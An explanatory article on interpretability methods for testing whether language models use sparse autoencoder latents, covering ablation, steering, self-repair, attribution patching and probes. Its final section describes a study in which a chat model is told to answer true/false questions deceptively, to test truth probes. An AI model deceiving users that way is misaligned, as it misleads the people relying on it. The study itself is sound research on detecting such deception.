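# Testing whether a language model uses the latents of a sparse dictionary

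## Dictionary latents and what it means for a model to use one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a larger network's internal activity as a combination of a few parts from a big dictionary. Since 2023, researchers who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs have applied SAEs to language models ranging from one-layer toy models to commercial chatbots. Many of the parts look meaningful. One responds to Arabic script, for example, and another to bugs in computer code. This doesn't show that the model uses them, so researchers have developed several kinds of test to find out whether it does.

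### From the residual stream to latents

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it, so the residual stream at any depth includes the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a raw score for each possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

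Individual numbers inside a model are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause of such mixtures is superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes superposition as a network representing more concepts than it has neurons, and so giving each concept a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find those directions.

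Write h for the activation vector at one token. The SAE first computes a much longer vector z, in which each entry belongs to one unit of the dictionary, called a latent:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

The function f keeps most entries at zero, in the simplest case by replacing every negative number with zero. Each row of the matrix W_enc is the encoder direction of one latent. The SAE takes the dot product of h with that row, adds the latent's bias from b_enc and applies f. If the dot product is 5 and the bias is −2, the latent fires with an activation of 3. The SAE then rebuilds the original vector:

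ĥ = b_dec + W_dec z

Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, and a latent with activation 3 adds three times its decoder direction to the reconstruction. The encoder direction determines when the latent fires, and it can differ from the decoder direction. Many papers call a latent a "feature", a word also used for the concept the latent represents.

The reconstruction is never perfect. The part it misses is the error term, e = h − ĥ, so the original activation h equals b_dec + W_dec z + e exactly. The error term can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The error term therefore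 held up to 35% of the variance, and the model's later layers receive it along with the reconstruction.

Training reduces the squared length of the error term and the total activation of the latents. Neither depends on the model's output, so an SAE learns from the activations alone, without information about what later layers do with them. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without recovering the directions that make them up. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

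### How latents get their labels

The latents of a trained SAE are numbered but unnamed. Researchers name them by collecting passages on which a latent fires and looking for what the passages share. Bricken and colleagues had one author score latents and neurons blind, then gave a similar task to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude wrote a description of each latent from examples and used it to predict the latent's activation on unseen tokens. Templeton and colleagues had a later Claude model grade about 1,000 firings of a latent on a scale from 0, where the description is unrelated to the text, to 3, where it fits cleanly.

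These labels can be very accurate. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. Templeton and colleagues also found that strong activations matched the labels better than weak ones. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present.

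Such a label describes the text that leads up to a latent firing, but gives little information about what the model does next. Bricken's team also checked which output tokens each latent made more likely, but that is much easier in a model with one layer than in one with dozens.

### Three claims about a latent

To say that a model "uses" a latent can mean any of three things:

1. Firing: the latent is active when a certain concept is present in the text.
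2. Effect: changing the latent's activation changes the model's output.
3. Use: the unmodified model, running on ordinary text, computes its output partly by way of this latent.

Suppose a sensor in the wall of a house controls the boiler, and a dial thermometer hangs in the hall. The thermometer's needle tracks the temperature, but pushing it up a few degrees does nothing to the boiler, so this is firing without effect. Now suppose there is an emergency cut-out switch just past the top of the dial, where the needle never goes in normal weather. Forcing the needle off the scale trips the switch and stops the boiler. Moving the needle has now changed the heating in the direction that the label "warmth" would predict, but this is effect without use, because the wall sensor still controls the boiler on ordinary days.

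The same thing can happen with vectors. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, give an example that follows a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues. Let an activation consist of three numbers: an idle one that nothing downstream uses, a dormant one that could affect the output but normally stays at zero, and a working one. The output is the dormant number plus the working number. Prompt A gives (2, 0, 1) and prompt B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. An experimenter picks the direction (1, 1, 0), measures how much of A's activation lies along it, and copies that amount into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The transplant looks completely successful even though the working number, which carried the whole difference between the prompts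 in the unmodified model, did not change. The copied amount came from A's idle number and affected the output through B's dormant one. Lamsiyah and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not suggest that every trained SAE behaves this way.

A model may use a latent and still give the same answer when the latent is removed, because a second pathway carries the same information. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the latent is irrelevant.

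Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others, as a latent that Templeton and colleagues studied in Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates. It fires on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python function, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. The researchers noted that this showed only a response to bugs, and that showing an influence on behaviour would need different experiments. So they fixed the latent at three times its maximum activation while the model read correct code, and the model went on to write an error message. When they fixed it at a strongly negative value with buggy code in the prompt, the model gave the result that bug-free code would have produced. These experiments show that changing the latent affects the model's output, but not how much the model relies on it when nobody interferes. Templeton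 and colleagues made the same reservation about latents for hatred and slurs, where forcing one to 20 times its maximum produced racist text but did not show that the model would write such text in normal operation.

### An older version of the problem

Before SAEs became popular, researchers working on probing had already found that a model may not use everything its activations contain. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. An encoder direction works similarly, except that nobody chose the property in advance. By 2020, researchers had good reasons to doubt that a probe's success revealed anything about whether the model used the property. Hewitt and Liang had shown in 2019 that probes could beat chance even on linguistically meaningless labels, and Ravichander and colleagues had found that models encode linguistic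 properties that their task does not require.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted a property from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear classifier to detect the property, projected the activations to remove the directions the classifier relied on, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the classifiers did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted an equal number of random directions.

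A probe could read coarse part-of-speech tags with 92% accuracy, and deleting them from BERT's final layer cut word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting random directions cut it only to 89.7%. Phrase boundaries were also easy to read, at 83 to 85% against roughly 59% for guessing, but deleting them did not hurt word prediction. Its accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2% when phrase beginnings were deleted and to 94.3% when phrase ends were. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance for word prediction.

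The result is limited because the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and it may also remove correlated information. In those tests, BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, deleting phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than the random control did, and the information mattered most in the middle layers. BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still represent them in later layers, where they no longer have any effect. This possibility matters for SAEs because researchers train an SAE on one chosen layer, and a latent there can accurately record information that the model no longer uses.

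### What the early SAE papers claimed

Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data and have no relevance to the network's function. But they argued that any sensible pattern in a latent's downstream effects must come from the model, because SAE training doesn't use the part of the model downstream of the activations.

Bricken and colleagues looked for such patterns in a one-layer transformer, whose 512 neurons they had decomposed into 4,096 latents. The Arabic latent's decoder direction raised the logits of Arabic characters. Setting the latent to zero on real Arabic text made the model's predictions worse, and holding latents at a high value led the model to generate text that fitted those latents' labels. They also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of its latents each responded to a single token,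 and the rest made little sense. They concluded that the model was using the latents they had found, but took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of such parts or the parts are a convenient description after the fact.

This is fairly strong evidence for the latents the team examined closely. Zeroing a latent on text where it fires naturally is a closer test of use than forcing it on. In a one-layer model, the path from latent to logits is also short and almost linear, so the latent has few indirect ways to affect the logits. But the team chose those latents because they were easy to analyse, and a deep model lacks this short path.

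Templeton and colleagues extended the causal claim to a deep model. They wrote that latents "both respond to and behaviorally cause abstract behaviors", and they regarded their clamping experiments as compelling evidence that the labels matched the way the model used the latents. In one experiment, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping alone cannot support that conclusion, because many of these experiments held a latent at several times its highest natural value, often on text where it would otherwise have been inactive. The team also set latents to zero one at a time on ordinary prompts, which tests use more directly, but described its main example as somewhat cherry-picked. They acknowledged in the abstract that rigorous methods for checking whether latents capture the model's computations were still lacking.

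### Grading the evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed work up to October 2026 and sorted the evidence by the claim it is meant to support. The table paraphrases the three parts of their scheme that matter most here. A fourth part covers latents as predictors.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes the latent | Hand-picked passages on which it fires | The label predicts firing on unseen text, with and without the concept | The label survives near-misses and counterexamples, and tells the latent apart from similar ones |
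| The latent has a role in the model's computation | It fires alongside other latents, or an edit without proper controls changes behaviour | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Tests that vary the meaning of the input, control for the error term, and check other pathways or the links between latents |
| The latent can control behaviour | A few successful examples | Better results than a baseline, with other abilities checked | Fair comparison with rival methods, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

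On this scale, a successful intervention is only moderate evidence that a latent plays a role in the model's computation, however much the output changes. The code-error experiments provide moderate evidence at best, because they used only a handful of prompts and one of the behaviours was sensitive to the exact wording. The grades apply to individual claims, not whole papers, so a single experiment can rate well on one row and poorly on another. In particular, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent may remain useful for controlling a model even after the account of how the model computes with it has failed.

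## How researchers intervene on a latent

Researchers can see when a latent fires by running the model, but they have to change the latent to test whether it has an effect or whether the model uses it. They pause the model at the layer where the SAE reads the activation, change the latent's value, and run the remaining layers. Two teams that both report "ablating a latent" may have run different experiments, because the result depends on the new value, how they treat the error term, which tokens they intervene on, and which output they measure.

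### Five interventions and a worked example

Take a latent with activation z and decoder direction d. The activation vector h contains z times d, so moving the latent from z to a new value z′ gives:

h′ = h + (z′ − z) d

Zero-ablation, mean-ablation, patching and clamping follow this formula and differ only in the choice of z′. Steering adds a fixed multiple of d regardless of z.

Suppose h = (3, 1) and two latents are active. Latent A has decoder direction (1, 0) and activation 2. Latent B has decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 1. With no bias, they rebuild (2.6, 0.8), which leaves an error term of (0.4, 0.2). Suppose also that the later layers compute one number, F = 2h₁ − h₂, which is 5 here. These are the results of editing A:

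| Intervention | Formula | Value used for A | New h | New F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | h − z d | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Mean-ablation | h + (z_mean − z) d | average of 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | 2 |
| Patching | h + (z_other − z) d | 3, from another prompt | (4, 1) | 7 |
| Clamping | h + (c − z) d | c = −4 | (−3, 1) | −7 |
| Steering | h + α d | α = 1 | (4, 1) | 7 |

Zero-ablating B instead gives (2.4, 0.2) and an F of 4.6. A's activation is only twice B's, but removing A changes F ten times as much. B's direction raises both h₁ and h₂, whose effects on F mostly cancel.

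Patching and steering happen to give the same result here. On a token where A is inactive, patching would add three times A's direction, but steering would still add it once.

In most SAEs a latent's activation cannot fall below zero, so clamping it to −4 differs from removing the latent because it pushes the activation past the point where the latent is absent. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on SAEs whose latents can take either sign, gives the usual interpretation, which is that a negative constant suppresses the concept and a positive one encourages it. The same paper describes directional ablation, which removes everything along a direction, whatever its source. Applied to A's direction, it changes (3, 1) to (0, 1) and F to −1. It removes 3 units, while zero-ablation removes only the 2 that come from A, because B contributes 0.6 along that direction and the error term contributes 0.4.

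Steering strengths from different dictionaries are also hard to compare. If one SAE's decoder directions are twice as long as another's and its latent activations are half as large, both SAEs produce the same reconstruction. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the same steering coefficient then produces a different edit. Steering by 1 moves the model's activation twice as far with the first SAE. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, deal with this by scaling every decoder direction to length one and rescaling the latent activations to match.

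### The error term

The formulas above keep the error term because they start from the original h. Some experiments instead pass on the edited reconstruction, b_dec + W_dec z′, which omits the error term. In the example, this omission alone lowers F from 5 to 4.4. Zero-ablating B then lowers F to 4, so B accounts for only 0.4 of the total drop of 1.

Researchers can catch this mistake with a null edit, in which they run the whole procedure with z′ equal to z. If the output changes, something other than the latent caused the change. Researchers who drop the error term can also compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, which gives the correct 0.4 in the example. This comparison is less reliable in a real model, because a latent's effect can depend on the rest of the activation, which dropping the error term has changed.

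Keeping the error term has a drawback too, because it may contain part of the concept, which then survives the ablation. If the output doesn't change, the model may still rely on the concept, and the SAE may have captured only part of it.

### Token positions and reference values

A latent has a separate activation at every token, so the experimenter must choose at which tokens to edit it. Guo and colleagues zero-ablated latents at every position except the first, but steered only at the last position, where the model predicts the answer. This choice can determine the result. If a latent fires on a country's name early in the prompt but never on the last token, zero-ablating it at the last token has no effect, however much the model relies on it earlier.

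The reference value matters as well. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, picks the right name to finish a sentence, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To remove an attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, they replaced its output with its average over a reference set of sentences. They argued against setting the output to zero because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's usual average. Averaging removes information that varies across the reference set but keeps what is constant. One name always appears twice in the original sentences, so an average over them would have preserved that clue. The team therefore used reference sentences with three different names.

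Zero is a more natural value for an SAE latent, since most latents are inactive on most tokens. For a rarely active latent, the average over general text is close to zero, so zero-ablation and mean-ablation nearly agree. The average over the task's own prompts can be far from zero. If a latent has an activation of 2 on every prompt in the set, mean-ablation over that set leaves it at 2 and doesn't test whether the model uses it.

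*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that a standard ablation can do more than remove the information a neuron carries. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on a false version of it. The midpoint, 3, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. Zero-ablation sets the neuron three units below that midpoint, while the value for the false statement is only one unit below it. This pushes the neuron well past "false" when the experimenter meant only to erase the difference. Mean-ablation lands near the midpoint on average, but it can miss by a lot on individual pairs. Resample ablation inserts the value from a randomly chosen prompt, so its strength depends on which prompt is chosen.

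### Which output to measure

F in the example could be a logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because other words could also come next. The logit difference is sensitive to small changes, but an edit that lowers both names' logits equally leaves it unchanged, even if the model would now write something else.

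Accuracy is a much coarser measure. Zero-ablating A cuts the odds in favor of the right answer from about 148 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but accuracy doesn't change because the right answer is still more likely. Clamping A to −4 flips the answer, so if we measured only accuracy, only this second edit would seem to have any effect.

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers can measure it on any text without preparing a pair of answers, but an average over many tokens can obscure a large effect on a few. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after the edit. It helps researchers find side effects because any change in the probabilities raises it above zero, but a high value doesn't show that the change was related to the latent's label.

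### Random controls and coherence checks

Almost any edit changes the model's output a little. A matched random control therefore applies the same intervention to other latents that fire about as often and as strongly. Only the effect beyond that of the control supports a claim about the chosen latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues also list random directions of the same length as the edit, which control for its size.

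Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, selected latents that fire more on story-like text, 2,529 in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and ablated each group as a whole. As a control, they ablated ten random sets of the same size. Two other language models then rated the edited models' writing from 1 to 5. The agency score, which reflects how prominently characters act and experience events, fell by 1.86 points in Gemma, compared with 0.36 for the random sets, and by 1.53 in Llama, compared with 0.06.

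The gaps are large, but the control only ensures that the random set has the same number of latents. Many latents in a big dictionary rarely fire, so removing a random set may change the activations far less than removing a set chosen because it fires on stories, and this difference could account for some of the gap.

Low story ratings might also mean that the model had stopped writing sensible text. To check for general damage, Liu and colleagues tested the edited models on elementary science questions. Compared with ablating the random sets, ablating the narrative latents lowered Gemma's score on an English story-completion test by 9.1 percentage points and Llama's by 6.4. On the science questions, Gemma scored 2.6 points higher than with the random sets and Llama 0.3 points lower. The team left GPT-2 small out of the writing tests because it could not reliably produce coherent text even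 before the edit, so a low rating afterward would have shown little.

### Self-repair

So far F has depended directly on h, but a transformer has more layers after the edit, and their outputs depend on the edited activation. Suppose a later component keeps the output from falling below 3. Zero-ablating A now lowers the output from 5 to 3, a drop of 2 instead of 4. Mean-ablating A to 0.5 and clamping it to −4 also give 3, so all three interventions now have the same effect on the output. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

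Wang and colleagues found the original evidence that transformers can compensate for removed components. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads copy the right name to the output. When the team removed all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started copying the name. The team suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so might encourage backups. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. For middle layers, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the lost logit.

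Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation as:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the observed change in the correct token's logit, and DE is the direct effect, the amount the component itself adds to that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the worked example, which uses F instead of the logit, self-repair is −2 − (−4) = 2.

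Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, mostly in later layers. It varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction could undo it. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing an attention head usually shortens this vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is amplified.

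Researchers disagree about what the rest is. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on after an ablation. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, gradually weakening the neurons that carried the judgement and measuring the response of 81 downstream directions. Of these, 68 responded reliably and almost linearly, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights, which oppose the signal less as it weakens. On this account, the small drop after an ablation is the component's true net contribution, because the counterweights were already cancelling part of its effect in the unedited model. The evidence covers one task in these four models, plus the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the method could test behaved as counterweights.

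Researchers can find hidden backups by removing the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When the experimenters ranked heads by the effect of removing each one alone, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, little better than chance. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew after the main heads were removed raised this to 94%. The same approach takes a lot of computation for latents, because 300 active latents form 44,850 pairs.

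All these experiments removed heads, layers or neurons, and McGrath and colleagues listed compensation for lost features as an open question. But a latent's contribution reaches later layers through the same residual stream, so models probably compensate for removed latents too.

### Estimating effects from gradients

An exact measurement takes one run of the model for each latent and prompt. With thousands or millions of latents, researchers often estimate the effects first. The gradient ∇F gives the rate at which F changes with each entry of h, and a single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, computes it. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the edit:

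estimated effect = ∇F · (h′ − h) = (z′ − z)(∇F · d)

In the example, the gradient is (2, −1). The estimate for zero-ablating A is −2 × 2 = −4, and for B it is −1 × 0.4 = −0.4. Both are exact because F is linear. After the backward pass, each further latent requires only a dot product. Guo and colleagues call the average of this estimate over prompts the intervention attribution.

The estimate is inaccurate when the output does not respond linearly to the edit. Suppose again that a later component keeps the output from falling below 3. At the starting point of 5, the gradient does not reflect this floor, so the estimated effect of zero-ablating A is still −4, while the true effect is −2. On a prompt where h is (1, 1), F would be 1, but the floor holds the output at 3. The gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect of raising A by 2 is also zero, but the actual edit raises the output from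 3 to 5.

Both errors occur in real models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimates for connections between model components were, on average, about twice as large as the exact effects. In one case it traced, the response flattened out partway through the change, much like the floor in the example. *AtP* (2024) documents missed effects in attention. A head that already attends almost entirely to one token hardly responds to a tiny change, so its gradient is close to zero even when a full-sized edit would redirect it. To correct this, the paper recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

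In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of attribution patching's error to the curvature of the layers after the edit. For each of 14 combinations of model and task, they measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect, because its estimate was 4.4 times too small. A researcher who tested only the 20 components with the largest estimates would have missed it.

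Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient at several points on the straight line from h to h′. With the floor at 3, the gradient along A's direction is 2 for the first half of the ablation and 0 for the second. The average is 1, which gives the correct effect of −2. In Zhang and Wang's tests, ten steps cut the error from 18% to 3% for name completion in GPT-2 small, but only from 69% to 64% for factual recall in another small model. Each step needs a separate backward pass for each component. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

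Researchers can use less computation by measuring a few effects exactly and using those measurements to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in a GPT-2 example. On single prompts, many of the remaining errors had the same sign. So they measured a sample of components exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26% less error than using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

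### Edits outside the natural range

Gradient estimates of the effect of editing an SAE latent also get worse as the edit grows, and Guo and colleagues found that most break down at five times the latent's maximum activation. Running the edited model gives the exact effect, but such a large edit may show little about how the model normally works, because later layers were trained on the activations that text produces and may not respond sensibly to others.

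A large edit can do unintended damage through normalisation. Suppose an experimenter steers by adding 20 times A's direction, so that h goes from (3, 1) to (23, 1). The second number is still 1, but the next layer first divides the vector by its length, which makes that number 0.04, compared with 0.32 before the edit. Whatever information it carried is almost lost, and a change in the output may come from that loss rather than from anything A's label describes.

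An edit can also leave the natural range without being large. Clamping A to −4 gives (−3, 1), which is the same length as the original vector, but A would never be negative on real text. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that an experimenter may switch on latents that never fire together, or edit several layers inconsistently. Even zero-ablation can leave the natural range if it removes one latent but keeps others that always fire with it.

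Setting a latent to a value it takes on real text is safer than setting it to an arbitrary constant, though it can still produce unnatural combinations. Lamsiyah and colleagues also suggest repeating the experiment at a range of strengths. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, the response was linear between the neurons' natural values for true and false statements and levelled off beyond them. If an effect appears only above the latent's highest activation on real text, it is evidence that the latent can affect the model, but not that the model uses it.

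## Why activation patterns do not show which latents matter

A large SAE has more latents than anyone can test by hand, so researchers usually narrow them down before intervening on any. Most run the model on many prompts, record how strongly each latent fires, and keep the latents whose activations rise and fall with the behaviour they are studying. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), for example, ranks latents by how much their average activation differs between two classes of examples. One of the latents it highlights fires on words such as "think", "remember" and "must". The paper does not claim that these latents cause reasoning, but researchers often go on to steer or ablate latents chosen this way.

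Guo and colleagues give an example in which an observational method ranked a latent with little effect above one with a larger effect. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. The method picked out 39 latents for questions of this kind. Zero-ablating its top-ranked latent moved the probability to 35.3%, while zero-ablating the 23rd moved it to 40.3%, although that second edit was only a quarter as long. The team picked this example after seeing its overall results, using a rule that required a case unfavourable to the observational method, so the example shows only that such cases exist.

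### What observations leave undetermined

Suppose two prompts have latent activations (h₁, h₂) of (1, 0) and (3, 0), and the model's output is 2 on the first and 6 on the second. The output could be 2h₁, 2h₁ + 5h₂ or 2h₁ − 5h₂, because h₂ is zero on both prompts. Steering by (0, 1) would change the output by 0, 5 or −5, and we cannot determine which from these two prompts.

Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Write H for the activations on a prompt, F for the function that the rest of the model computes from them, and Δ for an edit whose average over prompts is ū. The intervention attribution, the gradient estimate averaged over prompts, is:

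α = E[Δ · ∇F(H)]

Let V be the set of all directions that we can build from the differences between observed activations. Take any vector ζ at right angles to V and any observed activation x₁, and define a second function:

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

For every observed activation, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and F and F_ζ give the same outputs. Any statistic computed from activations and outputs is therefore the same for both, including correlations, differences between group averages and probe coefficients. But the attribution under F_ζ is α + ū · ζ. If any part of the average edit lies outside V, we can choose ζ to make this any number. The data then determine neither the size nor the sign of the attribution, and the same is true of the edit's exact effect. The proof assumes that we know nothing else about F that would rule out the added term.

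The share of an edit that lies outside V depends on the prompts. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length so that a probe could not just detect differences between answers. Their test groups held at most 11 prompts, so the activations in a group varied along at most 10 directions, while each token's activation has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. The median steering edit had more than 99.9% of its length outside V. Larger and more varied sets of prompts would reduce this share, and the result no longer applies once the average edit lies inside V. A researcher with access to the model's weights can also avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

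### Three reasons a probe can mispredict an edit

A probe can also be wrong about directions that the data do cover. Guo and colleagues analyse a simple linear probe. For each prompt, they take the dot product of the final token's activation with a latent's decoder direction, and fit a straight line that predicts the output from this score. The slope of the line is the probe coefficient, β. If an edit raises the score by 2 on average, the probe predicts that the output will change by 2β. Call this prediction ρ. Its difference from the attribution splits exactly into three terms:

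ρ − α = s + c − e

The Stein residual, s, comes from curvature. Suppose the activation is a single number, equally often −1 and 1, and the output is its cube. A straight line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. For an edit that adds 1 to the activation, the probe therefore predicts a change of 1 in the output, while the attribution is 3.

The omitted-variable term, c, comes from parts of the activation that vary together. Suppose the activation is H = (X, X), two numbers that are always equal, and the output is the second number, F(x) = x₂. The probe uses only the first number, and its slope is 1 because whenever the first number is higher by 1, so are the second number and the output. The probe therefore predicts that adding 1 to the first number will raise the output by 1. But this edit changes (X, X) to (X + 1, X), which leaves the output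 at X, so the true effect is 0.

SAEs can cause this by splitting one concept across several latents that tend to fire together. It also happens between token positions when an edit changes tokens that the probe does not use.

The edit–gradient covariance, e, matters for ablation but is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt. Zero-ablation makes a larger edit where the latent fires more strongly, and the model may also be more sensitive there. Suppose the activation is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is the activation squared, divided by 4. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and the average edit is −1, so the probe predicts −0.5. But the edit is 0 where the gradient is 0, and −2 where the gradient is 1, so the average attribution is −1.

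In this last example, the probe is right about the full ablation, which lowers the output by 1 on half the prompts and does not change it on the rest. The attribution is wrong because of curvature.

### How large the gap is in real models

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in four models, each with one public SAE, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, a method that scores each latent's importance while allowing for correlations between latents. They then measured effects on the log-probability of the right answer using 1,755 other prompts. The table gives the median size of the attribution relative to the probe coefficient under steering, then compares both kinds of prediction with the measured effects of zero-ablating single latents.

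| Model | Attribution as share of probe coefficient | Sign correct, gradient | Sign correct, probe | Correlation with measured effect, gradient | Correlation with measured effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

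Slopes estimated from small groups of prompts are noisy, and noise alone could make the coefficients look too large. To check this, the team simulated data in which the true coefficient equalled the attribution. The typical median ratio in these simulations was 7 to 23%, depending on the model. For every model, all 20,000 simulated medians were higher than the observed one.

The probe seems to predict signs less accurately than chance because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Their probe uses only the final token, so it predicts no change whenever the latent is inactive there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, 29 to 37% of the selected latents had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction of zero or nearly zero. Probes that used an average over all the prompt's tokens largely avoided this problem, but their predictions were still too large. The attribution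 was typically only 6 to 30% of the predicted change, and had the opposite sign in 16 to 54% of cases.

The gradient predicted the effects of small steering steps almost perfectly, as it should. Ablation is a harder test, and in the Gemma models the gradient usually predicted the direction of its effect correctly but was much less reliable about the size (the correlation was about 0.6).

The attribution estimate became much less accurate as the steering edits grew. When the team steered by an amount equal to a latent's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24% of the FDFI-selected latents, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, this rose to 65 to 74%. Accuracy also fell with larger edits when the team used the scores to find the latent with the strongest steering response in each of 28 combinations of model and task. At one maximum activation,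 the attribution ranked the right latent first in 16 of the 28, compared with 3 for FDFI, 1 for the probe coefficient and about 3 for random choice. At five times the maximum, it did so in only 5.

### A probe for truth

Even if probe coefficients are much too large, the latents most closely tied to a probe might still be the ones the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), using a truth probe from Bürger and colleagues (2024), which is a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model, 1,600 factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively.

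One ranking of the SAE's 16,384 latents used how closely each latent's decoder direction aligned with the probe. Another used the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits with respect to each latent's activation. The two top-100 lists shared 12 latents. About 0.6 would be expected by chance, so the rankings are related, but 88 of the 100 latents closest to the probe are not among the 100 to which the answer is most sensitive.

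The team then ablated sets of latents at the final token and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

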